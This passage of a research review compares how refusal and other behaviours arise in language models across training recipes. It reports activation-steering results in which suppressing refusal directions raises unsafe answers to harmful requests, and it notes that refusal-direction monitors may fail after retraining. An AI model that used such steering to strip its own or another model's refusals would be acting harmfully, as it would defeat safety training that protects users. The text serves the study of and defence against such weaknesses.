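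Reasoning-augmented SFT also changed where the difference between harmful and harmless requests was largest, though less consistently. After SFT or ORPO, the difference in Llama and Qwen peaked in the later middle layers and then declined. After reasoning-augmented SFT, it grew gradually through the network. Gemma didn't fit this pattern, because the difference kept rising in its late layers after ORPO.

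Other results depended on the model. In the middle layers of Gemma, the directions from all three methods became more alike. In Qwen, only those from SFT and ORPO did, and the directions converged least in Llama. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma may differ because Google trained it by distillation from a larger model, but they didn't test this.

The parts of the network responsible for refusal also varied. To find them, the researchers replaced activations from a harmful request with those from a harmless one and measured how far this shifted the model from refusing towards answering. A score of 1 means a complete shift, while a negative score means the component worked against refusal. In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from an attention head that worked against refusal (−0.33). After reasoning-augmented SFT, it came from an MLP block (0.90), the part of a layer that processes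 each token separately. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under all three methods.

The researchers then added each model's refusal direction and counted unsafe answers to 250 harmful requests. The table compares the rate of unsafe answers without the direction to the rate at the greatest strength they tried.

| Training method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 43.2% → 35.2% | 32.8% → 5.6% |
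| Reasoning-augmented SFT | 36.0% → 17.2% | 32.4% → 30.8% |
| ORPO | 3.2% → 2.8% | 16.4% → 7.6% |

Adding reasoning made the direction more effective in Gemma and much less effective in Qwen. The training method therefore had no consistent effect on how well one direction controls refusal. Gemma's ORPO version changed little because it had almost no unsafe answers left to prevent. Some of the improvement in Qwen may come from damage to the model, since the SFT version's score on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 30%. The Llama models lost nearly all their accuracy on that test even at half this strength, whichever method trained them.

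### How clean was the comparison?

The training data was different for ORPO, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as matched across methods. Both versions of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 safety prompts from the public BeaverTails dataset. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 BeaverTails prompts and none from Alpaca. The larger number of safety prompts and the lack of ordinary ones could partly explain why the ORPO models gave the fewest unsafe answers to adversarial requests in all three families. They also make any difference between ORPO and SFT hard to attribute to the method.

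The comparison between the two kinds of SFT is cleaner, but adding reasoning also changed how replies begin. After reasoning-augmented SFT, Gemma and Qwen began their replies to both harmful and harmless requests with a marker for the start of a chain of thought. According to Labunets, this first token can't teach the model to separate the two kinds of request because it is the same for both. That might explain why the difference between harmful and harmless requests grew gradually in Qwen instead of peaking early.

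Llama's results count against this explanation, because after the same training it also showed the gradual pattern, even though it often refused directly harmful requests with "I cannot" and no visible reasoning. The content of the reasoning examples may have mattered more than the first token. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, so GPT-4o's style is another difference between the methods.

The researchers used the same random seed throughout, so they can't say how much two runs of one method would differ. Even two runs of the same finished Gemma model disagreed on 18 of 256 harmless requests. The ranking of important components in Gemma after SFT or ORPO also changed a lot when the researchers resampled the requests. The broad similarity between SFT and ORPO directions is more convincing than the details about individual components, because it recurred in three models and the directions were fairly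 stable.

### Training a model to refuse in several ways

If pretraining forced refusal into a single direction, a new post-training recipe shouldn't be able to spread it across several. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to do so in five chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. "Fail-closed" is an engineering term for a system that denies access by default when part of it fails.

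In each round of training, they find a direction that controls refusal and block it, along with every direction from earlier rounds, while the model trains on harmful requests. The model can reduce its training error only by learning to refuse in some other way. They block nothing on harmless requests, where the training keeps the model's answers close to the original ones. They use 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 that only sound harmful.

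After ten rounds, adding any one of five directions made Llama 3 8B refuse more than 20% of harmless requests, and three of these each made it refuse more than 90%. With all ten directions blocked together, the model still gave unsafe answers to only 1% of harmful requests. Another version, trained with only the newest direction blocked in each round, also had several directions that could cause refusal, but blocking all of them together raised its rate of unsafe answers to 97%.

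The comparison shows that it matters how the directions work together, as well as how many there are. Wollschläger and colleagues had already found several directions in ordinary chat models, but Coalson and Hong argue that these don't work as backups for each other. Whether directions back each other up depends on the training. In the new model, the last five directions were barely active on harmful requests, and the model kept refusing when all ten were blocked. Coalson and Hong suspect that it had learned nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions can't detect.

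This result didn't require refusals with varied wording. The original models wrote the refusals used for training, so the openings were probably as repetitive as before. Coalson and Hong also tried training Gemma 2 2B on refusals written by Llama 3, which worked less well than Gemma's own. Repeated openings may encourage a model to learn a single refusal direction under ordinary training, but they evidently don't prevent it from learning several.

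All five models had already learned to refuse, so the study can't show what would result from training a base model this way from the start. It does show that a network pretrained on next-token prediction can refuse without depending on one direction. Models may still naturally tend to rely on a single direction, since it took deliberate pressure to avoid it. That tendency could come from the pretrained network, from the way gradient descent reuses what already works, or from the ordinary safety data.

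### Models with a different pretraining objective

Diffusion language models allow the reverse test because they keep familiar safety training but change the pretraining objective to filling in hidden words. To answer a request, a model such as LLaDA starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions and repeats until no blanks remain. It can therefore fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning.

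*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaDA 8B and another diffusion model, Dream 7B, and found that both refuse in familiar wording. On two standard sets of harmful requests, about 97% of LLaDA's safe answers followed the pattern of "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". In one of these sets, the base version gave unsafe answers to 86.3% of the requests and the chat version to 1.3%, so nearly all of this safety came from post-training.

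The words "sorry" and "can't" most often appeared within the first 8% of steps and near the beginning of the reply. Unlike an ordinary model, a diffusion model doesn't have to choose its first word first. To separate the effects of time and position, Wang and colleagues placed a refusal sentence in the blank reply before the base version of LLaDA began to fill it in. Placing the sentence at the start of the reply reduced unsafe answers from 86.3% to 7.7%, and placing it three-quarters of the way through reduced them to 41.9%. Setting a refusal early therefore reduces unsafe answers even when the words come later in the text, although the effect is greatest at the beginning.

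These experiments studied words and not activations. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies activations, and it reports that a single direction can control refusal in diffusion models too, and that directions transfer between English and Chinese. A direction computed at tokens before the request worked as well as one computed after it. This wouldn't work in an ordinary chat model, where earlier tokens can't carry information about later ones, but tokens in a diffusion model can draw on text on both sides.

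The paper also tried its direction in an ordinary language model, found no effect, and concluded that such representations depend on architecture. That conclusion seems too strong. Separately trained models can use entirely different coordinates for the same concept, so a vector from one will often fail in another even if their mechanisms are alike. A better test is to compute a direction separately in each model, and this finds one in both kinds of model.

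Next-token pretraining is therefore not necessary for a refusal direction. Under the illustrative probabilities used earlier for a chat model with a different pretraining objective, finding the direction would shift even odds to 3 to 1 in favor of the recipe. LLaDA is a better example than Dream, which started from the weights of Qwen 2.5, an ordinary next-token model. But LLaDA also learned to predict missing words from human text, so something its objective shares with next-token prediction could still contribute.

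### Does the distinction matter in practice?

Someone might reasonably object that none of this matters if every developer uses the same recipe, because a finding that depends on the recipe would hold in every chat model people use. An engineer could rely on it without knowing why it holds.

But safety training already varies. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes several recipes for reasoning models. One trains on short, standard refusals, another on long chains of thought from a stronger model, and a third on a brief safety reminder at the start of the reasoning. Others use small, carefully filtered datasets or corrections to the model's own unsafe answers. These recipes differ in features that seemed to affect the refusal mechanism, such as the opening words and the use of reasoning.

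Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced and NVIDIA adapted for Nemotron, is an example of a changed training recipe. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), a reasoning model first receives a request with the relevant safety policies and writes a chain of thought and an answer. A reward model filters out bad examples. The developer then removes the policies from the remaining prompts and trains a model on these examples by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), often followed by reinforcement learning. The model learns to recall and apply the policies without seeing them in the prompt, so its first words no longer have to be a refusal.

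Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the original finding seems weaker in reasoning models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) similarly finds that refusal in a reasoning model depends on its activations and its chain of thought. Suppose a company monitors the refusal direction to predict when its model will decline a request. If the direction comes from the training recipe, the monitor could stop working after an update to the safety training, even if the base model stays the same.

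The distinction also affects what developers can do about a weakness. The fail-closed experiments suggest that they can reduce it by changing post-training, which is far cheaper than changing pretraining. If pretraining on text inevitably produced a single point of failure, developers would have to pretrain differently or add safeguards outside the model.

### What survived the changes

The recipe explanation also has a difficulty, because quite a lot stayed the same across recipes. Directions that influence refusal appeared after SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. In all three models that Nguyen and colleagues trained, the layers that most affected refusal were late in the network under every method. Even the fail-closed models had individual directions that could make them refuse. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in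 Language Models* (2026) still treats the number of directions that refusal requires as an open question.

Some behavior from before the new training survives too. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six models on reasoning generated by seven others. A newly trained model's activations were closer to the original model's when it gave an unsafe answer than when it gave a safe one. The pattern persisted after reinforcement learning. The six original models were already chat models, so the surviving behavior could come from their pretraining or their earlier post-training.

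Part of what survived may follow from the architecture. A transformer scores each possible word by how well the last activation lines up with that word's vector, and diffusion models choose their words in the same way. Some direction in the last layer will therefore make "I'm sorry" more likely, whatever the training recipe. So researchers could keep finding directions that cause refusal under every new recipe without learning anything about next-token prediction. But the architecture doesn't explain why directions in the middle layers distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or why suppressing one of them can stop a model from refusing.

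## How does refusal compare with other findings that hold across models?

A shared post-training recipe could explain the refusal direction because all thirteen chat models in the original study had learned to refuse. It can't explain a finding about models with no post-training, and this explanation is much easier to test when a developer releases a model from every stage of training. The problem varies widely across four other findings, which concern phases in pretraining, the values Olmo 3 expresses, a form of introspection in Claude, and similar internal representations in models from eight families.

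### Phases in pretraining

Early in training, a language model mostly predicts common words. Later its predictions depend more on the words that came just before. Researchers describe this shift with n-grams, sequences of $n$ words. A word's unigram probability is its frequency, and its 5-gram probability is how often it follows the preceding four words. "States" is not an especially common word, but after "President of the United" its 5-gram probability is close to one.

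Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed this change through 1,418 checkpoints. Each checkpoint assigned probabilities to about 78,000 words in sentences that were absent from the training data. The researchers then fitted the equation

$$\log p_{\text{model}} = \beta_1 \log p_{\text{unigram}} + \beta_5 \log p_{\text{5-gram}} + \beta_s\, s + \text{constant},$$

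where $s$ is how similar the word is in meaning to the words before it. Each coefficient measures how closely the model's predictions follow one of these quantities after accounting for the other two.

Every model went through the same three phases. First, $\beta_1$ rose sharply while $\beta_5$ stayed near or slightly below zero. Then $\beta_1$ fell and $\beta_5$ rose. Finally, the changes slowed. At the peak of $\beta_1$, the equation explained 86–98% of the variation in the models' predictions. After the earliest training steps, it always explained at least half.

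The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on one of two text collections, the Pile or OpenWebText. To vary the architecture, Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 small models themselves, six each of transformers, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). They trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures.

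A post-training recipe can't explain this result, because the models had no post-training. The transformer design isn't necessary either. But all the models were trained on English text with the next-token objective, and the 18 small ones also shared a tokenizer. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the objective may be the largest factor, perhaps the decisive one. This is plausible, because learning which words are common is an easy first way to predict text better. But English has the same word frequencies whatever the objective, so a model that learns to fill in hidden words might go through similar phases. Testing such a model would help separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the text.

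The evidence is also uneven across architectures. The Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and saw only about two billion tokens of OpenWebText, so the researchers varied size and dataset only among transformers. The order of the phases seems to be general, but their timing varies. Larger Pythia models usually reached them earlier than smaller ones, while the larger of the two GPT-2 models reached them later.

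### Where Olmo 3 gets its values

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked the values that Olmo 3 7B expresses at each stage of its training. They used nearly 44,000 requests, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. A judge model rated how strongly each answer favored either value, and they ranked the values by how often each one won. Values related to safety rose in the ranking during SFT and fell during DPO, and reinforcement learning changed little.

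The researchers could partly predict the changes during DPO without training the model. If $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the model's activations on the preferred and rejected answers in pair $i$ of the DPO data, and $v$ is a direction for some value, the prediction is

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}) \cdot v.$$

A high score means that the preferred answers express the value more than the rejected ones. The Spearman correlation between the scores and the actual changes was 0.741, where 1 would mean that their rankings matched perfectly. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a further experiment on 16,000 pairs, the values associated with refusing rose. This is good evidence that the preference data caused at least part of the change.

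However, Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less often. A refusal can count as expressing a value, as when declining to reproduce a protected work counts as respect for intellectual property. A change in how often the model refuses can therefore shift dozens of the 265 values at once, and the prediction method may have detected only that change.

This also affects comparisons between developers. On the same test, Claude models ranked values associated with refusal highly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them low. Two chat models could appear to share a whole system of values just because they refuse about equally often.

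*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) helps separate the effects of the training method from those of the data. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, a preference for harmless options appeared at the DPO stage. OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same sequence of methods but never developed it. The Instruct model's preference pairs compare chat answers, while the Think model's compare a strong model's reasoning with a weak model's. DPO alone evidently isn't enough to create the preference. DPO made one Olmo model favor harmless options and another rank safety lower, possibly because the two studies used different tests and model sizes.

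### Do chat models share values and political leanings?

If post-training data can set a model's values, chat models may agree because their developers chose similar data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how strongly the data can affect those values. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on survey questions that divide two groups of people, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied the share of training answers that matched each group's majority view, ten percentage points at a time.

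All three models adopted the more common view and exaggerated it on the questions covered in training. Of Llama's answers that matched either party, between 0% and 99% matched the Democratic majority, depending on the mix. The sequence of training methods affected the exaggeration more than the choice of model did. Liu and colleagues then used the trained Llama models to teach smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. The students picked up their teachers' preferences even when the distillation data contained no explicit opinion questions. A Qwen model could therefore share a Llama model's opinions through distillation alone.

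Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found a similar result for six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of each scale. The models adopted whichever end the researchers chose, even when they had initially leaned the other way.

These experiments show what one-sided training can do, but ordinary post-training data may be less one-sided. For political leanings, pretraining text seems to matter too. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose pretraining datasets don't overlap. The pretraining data contained 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio was 6.3 in Olmo's SFT data and 4.5 in its DPO data. The base version of Olmo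 3 already leaned in the same directions as the later versions on eight policy issues, including welfare and migration.

The average correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data was 0.88, but each correlation is based on only eight issues. The stances in different pretraining datasets also correlated with each other, at 0.96 on average, so Olmo's stances would probably correlate well with Falcon's data, which Olmo wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish a cause.

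Different models agree on some political questions. For *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), Osman, Kutlu and colleagues collected 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries and asked nine models in seven ways where they stood on each post. Most of the models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. This agreement could come from pretraining text, post-training data or both. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which base models were often fairly neutral and chat models leaned further left, which suggests that post-training adds to the leaning. But base models follow instructions less reliably, as Ceron and colleagues note, so some of their apparent neutrality may just be inconsistent answering.

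Post-training can also have the same effect on different models without giving them the same values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 106 models in *Do LLMs Have Values?* and found that instruction tuning made the values a model expresses more consistent but shifted them in different directions across models. It moved Qwen's values almost directly towards the human average, but moved those of earlier Llama models in a quite different direction.

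The most direct evidence against a fixed political leaning comes from training a model on different text. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3 8B, one trained further on political articles from Wikipedia and the other on articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. The original model and the Wikipedia version were more easily persuaded by left-wing users, while the Grokipedia version was more easily persuaded by right-wing users. So if ten chat models share a leaning, there is little reason to attribute it to language modeling itself. Similar pretraining text and similar post-training data are both better explanations, but current studies don't settle how much each contributes.

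### Introspection in Claude but not in Llama

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some Claude models can sometimes tell when a researcher has changed their activations. The researcher computes a direction for a concept, adds it to the activations and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. To meet the strict criterion, the model has to coherently answer yes and name the concept before writing anything that would give it away. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

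An independent researcher repeated the test on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, a very large open chat model, and found no successes in 400 trials with an injection and no false alarms in 80 trials without one. When the injection was weak, Llama wrote normally and didn't mention the concept, and when it was strong, Llama named the concept but wrote nonsense. The researcher tried five strengths, then a finer range around the point where the behavior changed, and several layers. Even if only one of the original five strengths had suited Llama, a 20% success rate at that strength would have produced about 16 successes in 80 trials.

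Llama's failure is more informative than another success, which would have fit almost any explanation. Llama also learned to predict the next token and went through SFT and preference optimization, so if those were enough to produce strict introspection in a very large model, Llama should have shown it. By contrast, researchers have found a refusal direction in nearly every chat model they examined, so they have had few failures to learn from.

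The failure doesn't show which difference between the models matters. The researcher tentatively credited the way Anthropic trains Claude's character. Comparisons between versions of Claude support some role for post-training, since the base models scored at or below zero and versions trained only to be helpful did worse than the standard ones. But Anthropic doesn't disclose Claude's size, and Opus may be much larger than Llama. Differences in size, architecture or pretraining data could also be responsible.

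The test was also different. The researcher ran Llama with its weights rounded to 8 bits, which may have disturbed its activations, and used different software to inject the concepts. He tried only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", while the Claude study used 50 to compare models and layers. Running Llama at full precision on all 50 would be fairly easy and would rule out several of these explanations.

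*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gets a different result with a looser criterion. It counts a model as detecting injections if the model answers yes more often with an injection than without one. Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and OLMo 3.1 32B all passed. Gemma's base version didn't, because it answered yes about 40% of the time in both cases.

In OLMo, the ability first appeared at the DPO stage. The table gives the detection rate minus the false alarm rate for several versions of the model.

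| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Released SFT version | −11.5 |
| Released DPO version | +9.8 |
| SFT version with more SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Base version with DPO and no SFT | +8.4 |
| SFT version with DPO on swapped preferences | −21.8 |

Removing any one subject from the preference data left the ability to detect injections intact, so the comparison between better and worse answers seems to matter more for this ability than what the answers are about. OLMo's preference for harmless options depended much more on the data. So "caused by post-training" can mean quite different things for two findings, even in closely related models.

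DPO can't fully explain the gap between Claude and Llama, because Meta also used it for Llama 3.1. Detecting an injection is also much easier than naming the concept. The released DPO version of OLMo did both in only 3.5% of trials with an injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a related criticism, that models notice an anomaly and then guess a common word. The paper itself objects that a model could detect an irregularity without representing its own internal state. *Latent Introspection* (2026) finds an even weaker effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probabilities the model assigned to possible answers reflected the injection, but it usually denied the injection in its written answers.

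### Similar representations with little effect on answers

Whether two models are "the same" also depends on what researchers compare. *Convergence Without Understanding*, from May 2026, covers 16 chat models from eight families and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Its main measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are two models' activations on the same problems, with the averages subtracted, then

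$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is high when both models treat the same problems as similar to each other, and it equals 1 if one set of activations is a rotated copy of the other.

The researchers divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models seem to represent questions similarly but process them differently to reach an answer. Gröger and colleagues showed that having few inputs can inflate CKA, but both figures come from the same models and problems, so this probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

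Models were also more alike on hard problems (0.897) than on easy ones (0.830). The gap was larger among four base models (0.962 on problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on problems that all four solved), so the pattern doesn't require instruction tuning. In mathematics, however, models were more alike on easy problems.

To find out whether the models use what they share, the researchers trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict when that model would be right, then applied it to another model, where it was 66% accurate. Removing the information the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of answers. A second version of this test, on 224 problems that most models solved, changed 5.5% of answers.

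The researchers conclude that models share information about correctness without using it much. The evidence for this is thin, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. The classifier found little shared information, so removing that information could hardly have changed many answers. The first test also used only the five problems that all 14 of the smaller models had solved. The drop in similarity between early and late layers is more convincing.

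Unlike this shared information, the refusal direction has a large effect on what chat models do, as suppressing it shows. This establishes that each model has a direction with that effect, but not that the same requests activate it in every model or that it developed in the same way. Similar outputs don't establish similar internals either, since models often choose the same wrong answers even though their later layers differ. The truthfulness direction transferred well between base and chat versions of Llama while the refusal direction didn't, so two versions of one model can match on one concept and differ on another.

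*The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports a similar split between a model's internals and its text. When the researchers pushed activations in a political direction, the base version wrote partisan text and the chat version stayed balanced. They conclude that the partisan structure survives inside the chat model. One part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. A partisan score computed from the activations shifted by exactly the same amount in both versions, but the size of that shift depends only on the angle between the added direction and the scoring direction, so it would have been equal whatever the two models had learned.

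*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that architecture predicts CKA, a measure of how similar two models' activations are, better than developer or data source. Three ordinary language models were more similar to each other than to FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions. However, FLAN-T5 also had a different pretraining objective, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A second similarity measure didn't distinguish the two groups.

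### What each comparison varied

| Finding | Pretraining objective | Pretraining text | Architecture | Post-training recipe | Measuring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction in thirteen chat models | Fixed | Varied, with unknown overlap | All transformers | Varied, but always with safety training | Fixed |
| Phases in pretraining | Fixed | Two English datasets | Three types | None | Fixed |
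| Values in Olmo 3 7B | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Varied by stage | Fixed |
| Strict introspection in Claude and Llama | Fixed, as far as is known | Varied | Details of Claude unknown | Varied | Similar, with fewer concepts and rounded weights for Llama |
| Similar representations in 16 chat models | Fixed | Varied, with unknown overlap | All transformers, with different details | Varied, with four base models as a check | Fixed |

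The Olmo study best isolates the effect of post-training, because the model's pretraining and architecture stayed the same, but it covers only one model. The comparisons across families cover many more models, but those models differ in several ways at once. For refusal, researchers have begun to combine the two approaches by training several base models with the same set of recipes. None of the five comparisons varied the pretraining objective, so none can show that next-token prediction is responsible for its finding.
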